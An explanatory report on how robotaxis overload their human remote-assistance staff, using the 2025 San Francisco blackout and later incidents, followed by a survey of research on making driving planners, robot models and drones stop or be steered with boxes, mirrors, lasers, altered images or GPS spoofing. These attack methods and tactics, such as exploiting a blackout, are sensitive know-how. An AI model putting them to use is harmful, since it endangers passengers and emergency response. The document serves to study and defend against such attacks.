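After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait ten minutes for help, even though the staff are working as fast as before.

This is an upper bound because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose the 60 requests a minute come from 600 cars, each of which sends one every ten minutes while it is moving. When 100 cars are waiting, the other 500 send only 50 requests a minute, so the queue grows more slowly as it gets longer. It reaches about 190 cars after ten minutes and eventually levels off near 300, half the fleet, when the cars still moving send as many requests as the staff can answer.

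The queue would also last longer than the surge that caused it. If demand fell back to 20 cars a minute with 300 waiting, the staff could clear only ten more cars a minute than joined the queue, so they would need half an hour to catch up. A ten-minute surge could therefore disrupt traffic for about 40 minutes.

The bound holds only for requests with the original cause. A car stopped at an intersection holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis, and some of those may also ask for help. Smith was struck by images of robotaxis blocking one another during the San Francisco blackout. If an assistant tells a car to go while another car is blocking it, it still can't move, so the order in which assistants answer requests matters as well as how many they answer. Smith doubts that a company can manage this well if its system treats each car as independent.

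### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Many traffic lights went dark. At a conference in early January, Waymo's representative declined to tell the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) how many cars had stalled, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks later, the company released some figures.

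Waymo (2026) told the commission in its January 30 filing that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. The company said the cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights in the first few hours. At about 3 PM it began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, the human assistants took longer to reply, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for replies. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

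The cars logged 1,593 stoppage events, which are stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. They also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a Waymo statement that Smith quotes. Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, which Waymo says was not the case, there would have been fewer than one for every four signals crossed. The software usually worked without help, but its occasional requests for help overwhelmed the staff because so many cars made them at once.

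More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on autonomously. In the rest, fewer than 64, Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the car, though some of those cars were parked out of the way. The percentage may make the evening sound better than it was, because a car that drives on after three minutes counts the same as one that drives on after an hour. The commission's judge had asked how long the stoppages lasted and whether the cars had passengers, but Waymo gave neither a duration nor a number of passengers. It said it tells riders in a stuck car to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened, though they can choose to leave. It also said its support staff contact riders when the software detects an interruption.

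The city's own records differ from Waymo's in several ways. The local transport agency submitted them on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| | Waymo | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| What it counted | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, from noon to 11 PM | 42 incidents that someone reported at a specific place, from 2 PM to midnight |
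| Ordinary level | Not given | Six incidents on the previous Saturday |
| Worst period | Requests surged from about 5 PM | Most reports came between 6 and 8 PM |
| Cars that first responders moved | Two that Waymo knew of | At least four |

The city considers its count much too low because its staff were busy with the emergency and had little time to log problems with robotaxis. It also says it can't always separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. The late peak would fit a queue that took time to clear, although people may also have waited before reporting a blocked street. Suspending the service stopped new rides, but the cars still had to park or return to a depot through the same dark intersections.

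Smith suggested three possible explanations soon after the blackout. The outage might have cut the wireless links, keeping advice from reaching the cars. The links might have worked, but the assistants might have had no recommendation that the cars' software would accept. Or Waymo might have received more requests than its staff could handle and lacked a good system for sorting and assigning them, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

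Waymo's account of a backlog fits the last of these best, though it would also fit a staff shortage, even if the system for managing the queue worked well. The outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), so lost connections may have contributed. They can't explain everything, because most of the cars eventually drove on by themselves. Nothing Waymo has published shows whether the cars rejected any of the advice.

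Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, told a federal safety forum in March 2026 that the usual safety redundancy had been counterproductive that night. She said the company should be able to identify places and times where the extra caution no longer helps, so that a car can proceed on its own assessment even if nobody has replied.

By late January, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. It had also built a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Both should help in the next blackout, but they are specific to traffic lights. A surge with another cause would reach the same staff through the same queue.

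### Ambulances and fire engines

Emergency crews who meet a stopped robotaxi also have to get help from the company, and during the blackout they had to wait for it. Between about 3 and 8 PM, the city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold, according to SFMTA. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

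The fire department's dispatch records for that day include three cases in which a Waymo got in the way. In one, at 2:20 PM, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get in. In another, an ambulance set out toward Natoma and 7th streets at 5:14 PM and came upon a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to ask Waymo to move it, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

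The last case began at 5:32 PM with a fire near Grant Avenue. The city immediately messaged the robotaxi companies to avoid the area, and repeated the message five minutes later. A Waymo still blocked one of the fire units. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was on hold ten minutes later.

The city does not say what happened to the patient who was waiting for the ambulance. The first of these cases came well before the surge in requests at 5 PM, so the backlog can't have caused all of them. But a shortage of help at the hotline would prolong any of them, whatever stopped the car.

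When a robotaxi is in their way, the procedure for firefighters is to approach it and try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they contact the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they can release it to a firefighter, who drives it away. This may be quick when someone answers, but it still takes a firefighter away from the emergency.

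The problem predates the blackout. In May 2023, a commissioner at the California Public Utilities Commission cited incidents of autonomous vehicles impeding first responders as a reason to collect more data. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company acted only after a text from the mayor. The blackout was the second time in about six months that the city had needed its mayor to get through to Waymo. The CNN investigation that Maxwell summarized in June 2026 also covered disruption of emergency responses.

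Waymo's representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" during the blackout. That is accurate according to the fire department's records. But even a few such instances matter more than a few ordinary delays, because a patient can die if a single ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

### What the official figures count

When that commissioner raised the issue in 2023, California required companies to report stops in detail only if there had been a collision. The commission's staff first proposed reports on every minimal risk condition (MRC) because they wanted to know where and when each one happened, how it ended and how it affected any passengers.

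The term "MRC" was a poor fit because a car that pulls over safely after a sensor failure has reached an MRC and may be in nobody's way, while a car that pauses at a dark traffic light to wait for advice may block an intersection without entering an MRC. The dispute over a minimum standard for the MRC is partly about whether such a pause should count as an acceptable stop. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the cars that someone had to retrieve in person. San Francisco thought a record of every call for remote assistance could be useful.

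In November 2024, the commission chose to track "stoppage events." A stop counts if the car has halted, can't proceed without outside help and stays there for a minimum time. Companies must report each stop of two minutes or more individually, including whether the car blocked a lane, a transit vehicle or a fire station and whether anyone was aboard. For stops of 30 seconds or more, they report monthly averages and similar fleet-wide figures. Timing starts when the car first halts, even if the halt was routine. If a robotaxi yields to a pedestrian and then needs help, the time spent yielding counts too.

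Under the companies' proposed definition, Waymo would have reported fewer than 64 events for the blackout instead of 1,593.

Waymo thinks the larger number overstates the problem because it may include stops caused by other people's erratic driving, a congested merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. It also argues that nobody can be certain a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the stop. This is a reasonable objection to treating all 1,593 as failures. A car in a traffic jam may ask for advice, get it and move off when the jam clears, as it would have anyway. But the definition excludes routine yielding, and the count leaves out stops shorter than two minutes. The commission preferred to collect too much at first and narrow the definition later.

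In the most recent figures, for July to September 2026, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops in which Waymo's remote staff helped a car in California. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. The statewide average was about 1,760 stops a day, and the blackout produced nearly that many in 11 hours in part of one city. The comparison is rough because the fleet has grown and it's unclear whether the quarterly total includes stops from 30 seconds or only from two minutes.

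Waymo's cars needed help at the same rate per mile as in the previous quarter, while driving 18% more miles and giving 3% fewer rides. If this continues, the staff's workload will grow with the fleet's total mileage, including the nearly half that the cars now drive without a passenger.

Crash statistics leave out nearly all of this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires reports of collisions that involve an automated driving system and cause injury or property damage. The rule doesn't cover a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything, or any of the fire department's three cases. Waymo reported 201 collisions to the state for the quarter, or one for about every 800 stops with remote help. Most of those stops were probably harmless, but the company's comparisons with human drivers are based on crashes, so they would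 not include harm from a delayed ambulance.

Much of the detail on stoppages is also secret. As of August 2026, the CPUC still listed Waymo's confidentiality claims as under review for every quarterly report on its commercial service since spring 2022. Waymo voluntarily disclosed the blackout total but said that doing so did not waive its claims over any other stoppage data.

San Francisco therefore can't see how long the stops lasted or where they were relative to fire stations and transit lines. It wants the commission to reject the claims, arguing that these are basic facts about public roads. A public map of where robotaxis get stuck would also help someone who wanted to trap one. That might justify withholding exact locations from the public for a while, but not from the city's emergency planners.

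### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

In March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis halted in Wuhan, stranding some riders for up to two hours. The cause was a failure in something the cars shared, not a blackout or a crowd. A shared failure is harder for a control room to handle than a series of separate breakdowns, because the requests for help all arrive at once and the fault may also affect the tools that staff use to answer them. Baidu has not explained the failure well enough to show whether it affected those tools, but the long waits show that the company couldn't get help to every car quickly. China afterward paused new permits for robotaxis.

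Waymos had trouble in San Francisco again on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. Dozens of the cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove them, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. One car with passengers drove over a lit firework. Nobody reported an injury.

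The cars here were stuck for the same reason as everyone else, at least at first. The city's transport agency apologized for its own failures that night, including bus lines half a mile long, so Waymo was clearly not the only cause of the gridlock. But a human driver running low on fuel can leave the jam early or pull into a driveway, while a robotaxi that loses power in a lane blocks it until a truck can get through the traffic. The remedies Waymo had introduced after the blackout helped little because no large set of traffic lights had failed.

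In a letter of complaint to the state, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that "reports indicated that public safety manual overrides did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Firefighters rely on the manual override when hand signals have failed and the company's staff can't move a car. If the override fails too, the car stays in the road and they can only call the company. Lurie's claim is secondhand, and Waymo's reported reply did not address it.

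Some residents want Waymo off the streets during big events. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that this might work as a short-term measure in some situations, but that people still have to get home from a night shift or get to work at the hospital. He called the gridlock a warning sign because next time it might trap people or delay firefighters.

Waymo did something similar to what the residents wanted when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on November 18, 2026. It tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand, and paused the service at around 11 AM, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another broke down elsewhere. Fewer cars on the road mean fewer requests for help, so this probably limited the disruption. It also left riders without the service in bad weather, and it works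 only for emergencies that someone can forecast, which excludes earthquakes, the disaster San Francisco's planners worry about most.

The city has asked the state to make companies prepare emergency plans, test them in exercises with local agencies and expand them as their fleets grow. Waymo told the commission in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for its rulemaking. Before CPUC staff approved its expansion in August, the company did describe its incident response teams and the ways it would communicate with riders in a major disruption, but the staff did not require it to show that these procedures would work. They consider the safe operation of the cars on public roads to be the responsibility of another agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles. (How much spare capacity a company should have to keep is a matter for the later discussion of remedies.)

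### Could someone cause a surge on purpose?

One evening in July 2025, Riley Walz, a software engineer known for pranks, gathered about 50 people on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and they all ordered a Waymo at the same time. Nobody got in when the cars arrived, according to KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025). Walz called it the first "Waymo DDoS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a website with requests until ordinary visitors can't use it.

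Each participant paid a $5 no-show charge, SFist (2025) reported, so the total was about $250. According to Fortune (2026), the pileup led Waymo to disable rides until the next morning. That was a sensible way to clear the street, but it also completed the denial of service, since nobody there could get a Waymo.

Each order in the prank was valid by itself, with no hacking or false signals, and the cars did what customers normally want them to do. The street ran out of room, but it's not clear that remote assistance was ever short of capacity that evening. Human drivers would also have found it hard to turn around in a dead end with 50 cars in it.

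The traffic cone protests of 2023 were also organized. That July, a group called Safe Street Rebel promoted a "Week of Cone" with an instructional video that told people to make sure the car was empty, according to Fortune (2023). Remote assistants can't remove a cone from a hood. If enough people placed cones on cars on the same evening, there would be too few staff to drive out to them, and that shortage would last much longer than a shortage of remote advice.

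Deliberately blocking a car can also take up more of an assistant's time than an ordinary request does. In the example above, the normal 20 requests a minute keep 10 of the 15 assistants busy. If each car with a person standing in front of it occupied one assistant for six minutes, five such cars would occupy the other five assistants, and a queue would begin with the sixth. A company can prevent this by having assistants move on from cars they can't help, but the passengers in those cars would then be left alone for longer. A larger pool of assistants would also be harder to overwhelm. However, Waymo's 70 assistants serve several cities, and an attacker needs to block only a few cars if ordinary demand already keeps nearly all of them busy.

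An attacker's easiest plan may therefore be to wait for an accidental disruption such as a blackout. Normally, a man who blocks an occupied robotaxi has to contend with a company that says it answers riders within about a minute and police who can reach the car. During a blackout, the human assistants would be behind with their work, the hotline would be busy and the police would be occupied elsewhere. He would need no accomplices or technical skill. No attack on passengers is known to have happened during a large stoppage, but that may be luck, since both have been rare.

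A surge as large as the one in December 2025 would be hard to produce by standing in the street, because it would take hundreds of people. Those who summoned cars would leave their names and card numbers with the company, and most people would gain little from taking part. A skilled attacker would do better to target a system that all the cars share. Experts told Fortune that attacks are more likely to target the wider systems around autonomous cars than to hijack the steering, and that disrupted communications could make it harder for a car to navigate safely even if the attacker can't control it. The halt in Wuhan shows how much a single failure in a shared system can stop. An attacker who could reproduce it would not need physical access to any car, though no one has shown that an attacker caused the halt.

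## Can an attacker provoke a stop with ordinary objects or false signals?

Researchers have made driving software stop on a clear road by placing boxes beside the road, and have made a test car's software brake for an obstacle that did not exist. Most of these results come from simulators and research vehicles, so they are better evidence of how the weakness works than of how often anyone could exploit it on a city street. Similarly, many drones hover, land or fly home when they lose a signal, so anyone who can interfere with the signal can trigger these responses.

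### Stopping for things that are not in the way

An ordinary denial-of-service attack overloads a system, much as Riley Walz's prank filled a dead-end street with taxis. In a semantic denial-of-service attack, the software instead works normally but gives up its task because it treats a scene too cautiously. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for this weakness in planners, the part of a self-driving car's software that decides whether to keep going, stop, turn or change lanes. They counted an attack as successful if the car made an emergency or permanent stop, or if it gave up a maneuver that the trip depended on, such as a lane change.

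The attacker in the study can't hack the car or send false signals to its sensors. The attacker can only add things that might be on any street, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, a pedestrian on the sidewalk or another car driving normally. These things must also stay out of the car's way. The study excludes boxes in the middle of the lane and people who block cars with their bodies, because the car ought to stop for them.

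An attacker might still prefer leaving boxes in the road to standing there, because boxes look like litter and keep the car stopped after the attacker has left. Wan and colleagues suggest that a rival company might do this to damage a competitor's reputation, or that someone with a political or financial motive might block the street in front of a fire station.

### When is a stop unjustified?

A computer can easily check whether a simulated car has hit something. Checking for too much caution is harder, because it requires a standard for when the car should have kept going. Wan and colleagues wrote a set of such standards, which they call planning invariants. Each one names a driving situation, sets conditions for the objects around the car, and says what the car should do if every object meets them. If *O* is the set of objects and *C*(*x*) means that object *x* meets its condition, the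 invariant for following a lane is

if *C*(*x*) holds for every *x* in *O*, the car does not stop

On a single-lane road, a car should not stop for a box that lies entirely outside the lane, a vehicle that is following it or driving in the opposite lane, or a pedestrian who is off the road and not heading toward the road. If the car stops for any of these, its planner has a flaw.

Wan and colleagues based these conditions on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook. They checked every flaw by hand and found no false alarms, but that result depends on accepting the conditions. Few people would object to the one about boxes. The one about pedestrians is more debatable, since someone standing at a crosswalk may be about to step off the curb. A car that waits a few seconds to find out isn't obviously wrong, though waiting forever is harder to defend.

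Their search tool, PlanFuzz, starts from a scene of a simulated car driving normally. It adds objects at random, and if an object breaks the conditions, it moves that object to a permitted place. Then it runs the planner, keeps the scenes that came closest to causing a stop, changes them slightly and tries again.

Measuring which scene is "closest" to a stop is difficult because a planner's output is usually just go or stop. Moving a box 10 centimeters nearer to the lane tends not to change that output, so the output alone doesn't show whether a search is making progress. PlanFuzz therefore also reads the numbers that the planner compares to make its decision. If the planner stops when the free width falls below 2.11 meters, a scene that leaves 2.2 meters is closer to a stop than one that leaves 2.5, even though the car drives on in both.

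With this guidance, PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find each flaw again from a suitable starting scene, compared with 208 seconds for random sampling and 165 seconds for a version that kept the guidance but did not enforce the conditions on objects. A standard tool with neither feature found none of the flaws in 24 hours. The method needs the planner's source code, which outside attackers usually don't have, so they would probably have to find flaws by trial and error or by watching cars get stuck by accident.

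### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested three planners in eight kinds of driving situation. Two of the planners came from different versions of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and the third came from Autoware, another open-source system. They report 11,912 starting scenes in their introduction but 28,789 in their evaluation, all drawn from 40 simulated drives.

PlanFuzz found nine flaws across all three planners, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by causing a permanent stop. The ninth could cause an emergency stop.

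One of the Apollo flaws comes down to simple arithmetic. The planner keeps a buffer of 0.4 meters between the car and any stationary object, and by default it takes the car to be 2.11 meters wide. If there is a box just outside each edge of the lane, the planner calculates

usable width = lane width − 2 × 0.4

That leaves 2.1 meters of a 2.9-meter lane, one centimeter less than the width of the car, so the planner treats the lane as blocked. On a road with only one lane, the car then stops permanently.

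| Lane width | Usable width with boxes | Planner's decision | Actual gap on each side of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 m | 1.9 m | Blocked | 30 cm |
| 2.9 m | 2.1 m | Blocked | 40 cm |
| 3.0 m | 2.2 m | Clear | 45 cm |

The boxes take up none of the lane. If someone removed them, the planner would count the full 2.9 meters and drive through the same space. Many human drivers would slow down and pass between the boxes with little thought.

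Autoware's buffer was 1.2 meters, so the same kind of flaw affected single-lane roads up to 4.35 meters wide, which includes most ordinary lanes. In a simulation with the complete driving software, the car stopped about 10 meters before the boxes. It was still there half an hour later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never leave.

They also tested this flaw outside the simulator. They marked out a lane in a parking lot, put a cardboard box and a trash can beside it, and manually drove a car past them while its laser sensor recorded the scene. When they fed the recording to Autoware, it detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame, so the flaw doesn't depend on a simulator's perfect measurements. But the software never controlled the car, so the test doesn't show what a self-driving car would have done from start to finish.

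The other flaws were mostly mistakes about what road users intended to do. At a four-way stop, Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived first and waits for them to leave. The list could include bicycles parked beside the road, which never leave, so the car waited forever at an empty intersection. Apollo could also count a car following close behind as occupying the next lane, so it gave up a lane change it needed to make, even though that lane was empty. If the other driver kept following, the Apollo car might never reach its destination.

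### Why most of the flaws had no simple fix

Wan and colleagues trace eight of the nine flaws to overly conservative planning rules. Three involved overly large buffers, and five involved judging other road users' intentions too cautiously. The remaining flaw was probably a programming bug, which a patch could fix.

A smaller buffer is the obvious remedy for the first group, but the developers may have had good reasons for the existing one. Sensors misjudge the edges of objects, cars don't follow their planned path exactly, and a gap that is comfortable at walking pace may be dangerous at 50 km/h. Wan and colleagues therefore suggest a buffer that depends on speed. If Apollo's buffer shrank to 0.25 meters at low speed, the car would need a gap only 2.61 meters wide and could creep through even a 2.7-meter lane. They warn that the right buffer also depends on the vehicle and the road, and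 leave the design to future work.

They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects. This seems less promising, because litter left by accident can look the same as litter left on purpose, and in both cases the car should pass if there is enough room. These flaws are therefore easier to deal with than a man standing in front of a taxi, who really is in the way. A planner that judged gaps and parked bicycles correctly would eliminate this exploit, and companies can run a search like PlanFuzz to find such flaws before releasing their software.

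### Did newer planners do better?

Wan and colleagues attacked versions of Apollo and Autoware that are now old, and later tests have had mixed results. None of those on driving planners repeated the attack with harmless objects. They were designed to find planning failures in traffic, some of which an attacker might be able to cause.

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Apollo 7.0, the next major version after those Wan and colleagues had checked. They put the simulated car on roads with one other vehicle and varied where that vehicle was and how it moved. In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviors, which they traced to 15 causes. For five of these causes, every hazardous behavior was a car staying still when it should have moved. Those five causes accounted for 30% of the 520.

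In one case, Apollo got stuck at a stop sign. The software stops a car there by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and only the part of the program that handles stop signs can remove the wall. The car had just failed to change lanes, so the software calculated a new route and reassessed the situation. By then the front of the car had crossed the stop line, and the software classified the situation as ordinary lane following. The wall could then no longer be removed, so the car never moved again.

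In another case, the trip ended because the car failed to reach its lane. The centers of two neighboring lanes were 3.88 meters apart, and the software accepted a maximum of 3.8 meters.

Kim and colleagues also found that a car running Apollo could get stuck behind a stopped vehicle near an intersection, because Apollo prohibited all lane changes there. An attacker could cause this by parking in the lane. But a parked car is a real obstacle, so this wouldn't meet Wan and colleagues' definition of an attack with harmless objects, even if most human drivers would go around the car.

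Apollo's fallbacks were unreliable as well. In 157 of the 520 cases, the car failed to make an emergency stop or pull over when instructed, and in 65 of those it kept changing its stopping place. Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, after which the problems disappeared with no apparent side effects. This is a little more encouraging than the 2022 results, since it suggests that some excessive caution is an error that engineers can correct without reducing safety.

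Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, judged caution by physics instead of driving norms. Suppose a car is about to merge onto a main road at a yield sign while another vehicle approaches at the speed limit. Merging is safe if

*T* ≤ *x*a / *v* and *B* ≤ *x*f

where *T* is the time the car needs to reach the merge point, *x*a is the other vehicle's distance from that point and *v* is the speed limit. *B* is the distance the car needs to brake after merging, and *x*f is the distance from the merge point to the next vehicle ahead. If the approaching vehicle is 60 meters away and the limit is 15 meters per second, it will arrive in 4 seconds. A car that needs only 3 seconds, and would then have room to brake, can safely go. If it waits, it is being needlessly cautious.

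Li and colleagues tested eight planners, including four that had learned to drive from data. Only Apollo was needlessly cautious in this sense, in 12.7% of its merges at a yield sign. But three of the four learned planners performed poorly in lane changes from every starting position tested, however far away the other vehicles were, so the result doesn't mean learned planners always make good progress.

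More often, the planners made the opposite mistake and moved off without enough time. The learned planners were more erratic than the others, and sometimes failed an easy case after passing a harder one. These results are a good reason not to fix overcautious planners just by making them less cautious.

A learned planner may not have a single number, like Apollo's 0.4 meters, that explains why it stopped. This makes its weak points harder for attackers to find, and harder for developers to find and correct. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attackers can still find them by computer search. It tested robot models that turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. Altered images made the robots stop acting and ignore later instructions in 76.2% of attempts on average, across three models and four sets of test tasks. A single image could freeze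 a model under many instructions. These tests used standard robot benchmarks and don't show that the same method would stop a car.

### Phantom obstacles

Wan and colleagues used real boxes, and the software usually had their exact positions. Other attacks make the sensors produce false readings. Many self-driving cars use lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A mirror can redirect a pulse to another object and back. The sensor calculates the object's position as if the light had traveled in a straight line, so it places the object behind the mirror, where there may be nothing.

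Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors to create phantom obstacles and hide real ones. They tested the attack outdoors on an experimental vehicle running Autoware, and then in a simulator. The false readings passed from the sensor to the planner and led to unsafe decisions, including emergency braking. The mirrors cost about $60 in total and needed no electronics, but the attacker had to know roughly where the car would drive.

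Attackers can also fire lasers at a LiDAR sensor. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested this on a moving vehicle running Autoware. A human drove the vehicle at night on a closed private road. The tests included attacks that hide real objects, which could make the car fail to stop.

An attack can fool a sensor without making the vehicle brake. *SoK* (2025), a survey that traces sensor attacks to their effects on the vehicle, notes that one published attack couldn't cause hard braking because it changed only the car's estimate of its own height. A planner may also ignore an obstacle that appears only for an instant or lies outside the vehicle's path.

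One defense is to compare several sensors, which Yahia and colleagues discuss along with thermal cameras and ways for a sensor to recognize its own light. But the car needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree, and each rule helps a different attacker. Suppose an attacker targets two sensors and has an independent 20% chance of fooling each.

| The car brakes if | Chance of creating a phantom obstacle | Chance of hiding a real one |
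|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 36% | 4% |
| Both sensors report an obstacle | 4% | 36% |

Hitting a real obstacle is usually much worse than braking for a phantom, so a sensible designer will favor the first rule, which makes phantom obstacles the easier attack. Better sensors would lower all four numbers, but the designer would still have to choose which mistake to make more often.

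### Cars on sale and robotaxis in service

Attacks that work on research software may not work on commercial vehicles. According to daily.dev, a news aggregator, a study presented in 2025 tested published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars. Some succeeded every time against a particular system, but the results did not carry over to commercial systems in general. One important reason was that these systems store the locations of signs they detect. This should make a real sign harder to hide, because the car needs to detect it only once, and it might make a false sign more effective for the same reason.

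Much less is public about the planners in robotaxis. Wan and colleagues could test only open-source systems because companies don't generally release their code. They argued that Apollo was representative because Baidu was already running a taxi service, but their results don't show that the taxis had the same flaws.

Commercial cars have stopped in similar ways by accident. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes at traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. The car called for remote help twice, which made things worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come. The car's screen showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspected the planner rather than the sensors, but Waymo had published no explanation. If they were right, someone could have caused the same stop by moving a few cones. That would also mean remote operators can't always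 get a car through a clear road, even though they should be good at recognizing one.

The studies of cars and robots vary in how close they came to real conditions:

| Study | What it used | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Boxes, bicycles, pedestrians and other cars | Simulator, plus a recording from a hand-driven car |
| Kim and colleagues | One other vehicle | Simulator |
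| Li and colleagues | Vehicles approaching and ahead | Simulator |
| Wang and colleagues | Altered images | Robot benchmarks |
| Yahia and colleagues | Mirrors | Experimental vehicle and simulator |
| Sato and colleagues | Lasers | Experimental vehicle with a human driver |

None of these tests involved a robotaxi carrying the public, but people have used ordinary objects to stop robotaxis in service by cruder means. San Francisco activists put traffic cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise cars in 2023, and another person tried to cover the sensors of Robert Moreno's Waymo. They needed no knowledge of the software, but they interfered with the car itself, whereas Wan and colleagues' attacker never touches it.

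Outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had used a subtler method, because a car that brakes for a phantom obstacle looks much like one with a software fault, and the company holds the sensor records that might distinguish the two. The existence of easier methods is probably a better reason to expect few such attacks, since someone who wants to trap a passenger can just stand in front of the car. Harmless-looking objects and false signals would appeal more to an attacker who wants to stop many cars or avoid being seen.

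### What drones do when they lose a signal

A drone uses power to stay in the air, so it can't stop and wait as a car can. Its fallback must either keep it flying safely or bring it to the ground. Consumer drones typically have several fallbacks, which their makers call fail-safe modes. A drone may fly back to its starting point when its battery runs low, or hover or land when it loses contact with its operator. If it loses its GPS signal, it can't reliably find its way home, so it usually hovers using its other sensors, or lands.

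Drones often lose GPS among tall buildings, so their makers had good reason to plan for it. But an attacker can also jam the signal, drowning it out, or spoof it, replacing it with a false one. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), a study from the South Korean university KAIST, found that what a drone does after losing GPS largely determines how an outsider can steer it.

Noh and colleagues wanted to protect sites such as airports and military bases by making intruding drones leave, which they called safe-hijacking. These sites use jammers, and a jammed drone generally hovers or lands where it is. That is a good result if the drone is carrying a camera, but if it is carrying explosives, the fallback leaves them at the site the guards are trying to protect. Nets have a short range, and shooting a drone down also leaves its cargo behind.

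They examined four consumer drones and sorted them by how they respond when GPS fails and when it returns.

| Drone | When GPS fails | When GPS returns |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard and Phantom 4 | Hovers without GPS | Hovers using GPS |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers without GPS | Resumes its planned flight |
| 3DR Solo | Hovers without GPS after repeated errors | Stays in fail-safe mode |

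A further type in their classification lands when it loses GPS.

The first two behaviors are vulnerable because the drone starts using GPS again as soon as it receives a signal, even a false one. A hovering drone constantly corrects for the wind. If a false signal indicates that it has drifted, it tries to fly back and so moves away from where it really was. A drone on a planned route corrects its path in a similar way. In both cases, whoever controls the signal can use these corrections to steer the drone.

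A drone like the Solo is harder for a hijacker to steer, because it stops using GPS once its fail-safe starts. The hijacker has to keep the false signal believable enough that the fail-safe never starts. The Solo tolerates a few errors before it reacts, since short interruptions are normal, so a brief flaw in the false signal may not trigger the fail-safe.

Noh and colleagues tested their methods in government-approved field experiments and in software simulations. The drones' direction of movement differed from the intended one by less than 20 degrees for the Phantom 3, 3 degrees for the Phantom 4, 10 for the Bebop and 9 for the Solo. Over a 500-meter flight, an error of 20 degrees would put a drone about 170 meters off course, and an error of 3 degrees about 26 meters. The larger error might be acceptable for clearing a drone from an open field but not for steering it between buildings.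 All four models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current drones would resist.

The recovery procedures were designed for accidents. When some consumer drones suddenly lose GPS, they wait for the signal to return and then rely on it, although Noh and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had expected drones to treat such a loss as a sign of attack. The drones' response is reasonable if they have flown behind a tall building, but it lets an attacker make them lose GPS and then supply a false signal.

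The Solo's stricter design also has a drawback. If a drone won't use GPS again after a real interruption, it can't finish its delivery or survey without help, and it has to land before its battery runs out. An attacker who only wants to end the flight therefore needs to cause just one interruption. A drone that readily resumes using GPS is harder to stop this way but easier for an attacker to steer. Whether it is worse for a drone to be stopped or steered depends on what it is carrying and what is underneath it.

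Having no safe mode at all would be worse than either. Noh and colleagues note that the motion sensors in most consumer drones aren't accurate enough for automatic flight without satellite navigation. A small drone with no fallback for jamming might drift into a building or crash, and the attacker wouldn't need to know anything about its software. Removing an exploitable fallback can therefore leave the attacker with a simpler attack that does more damage.

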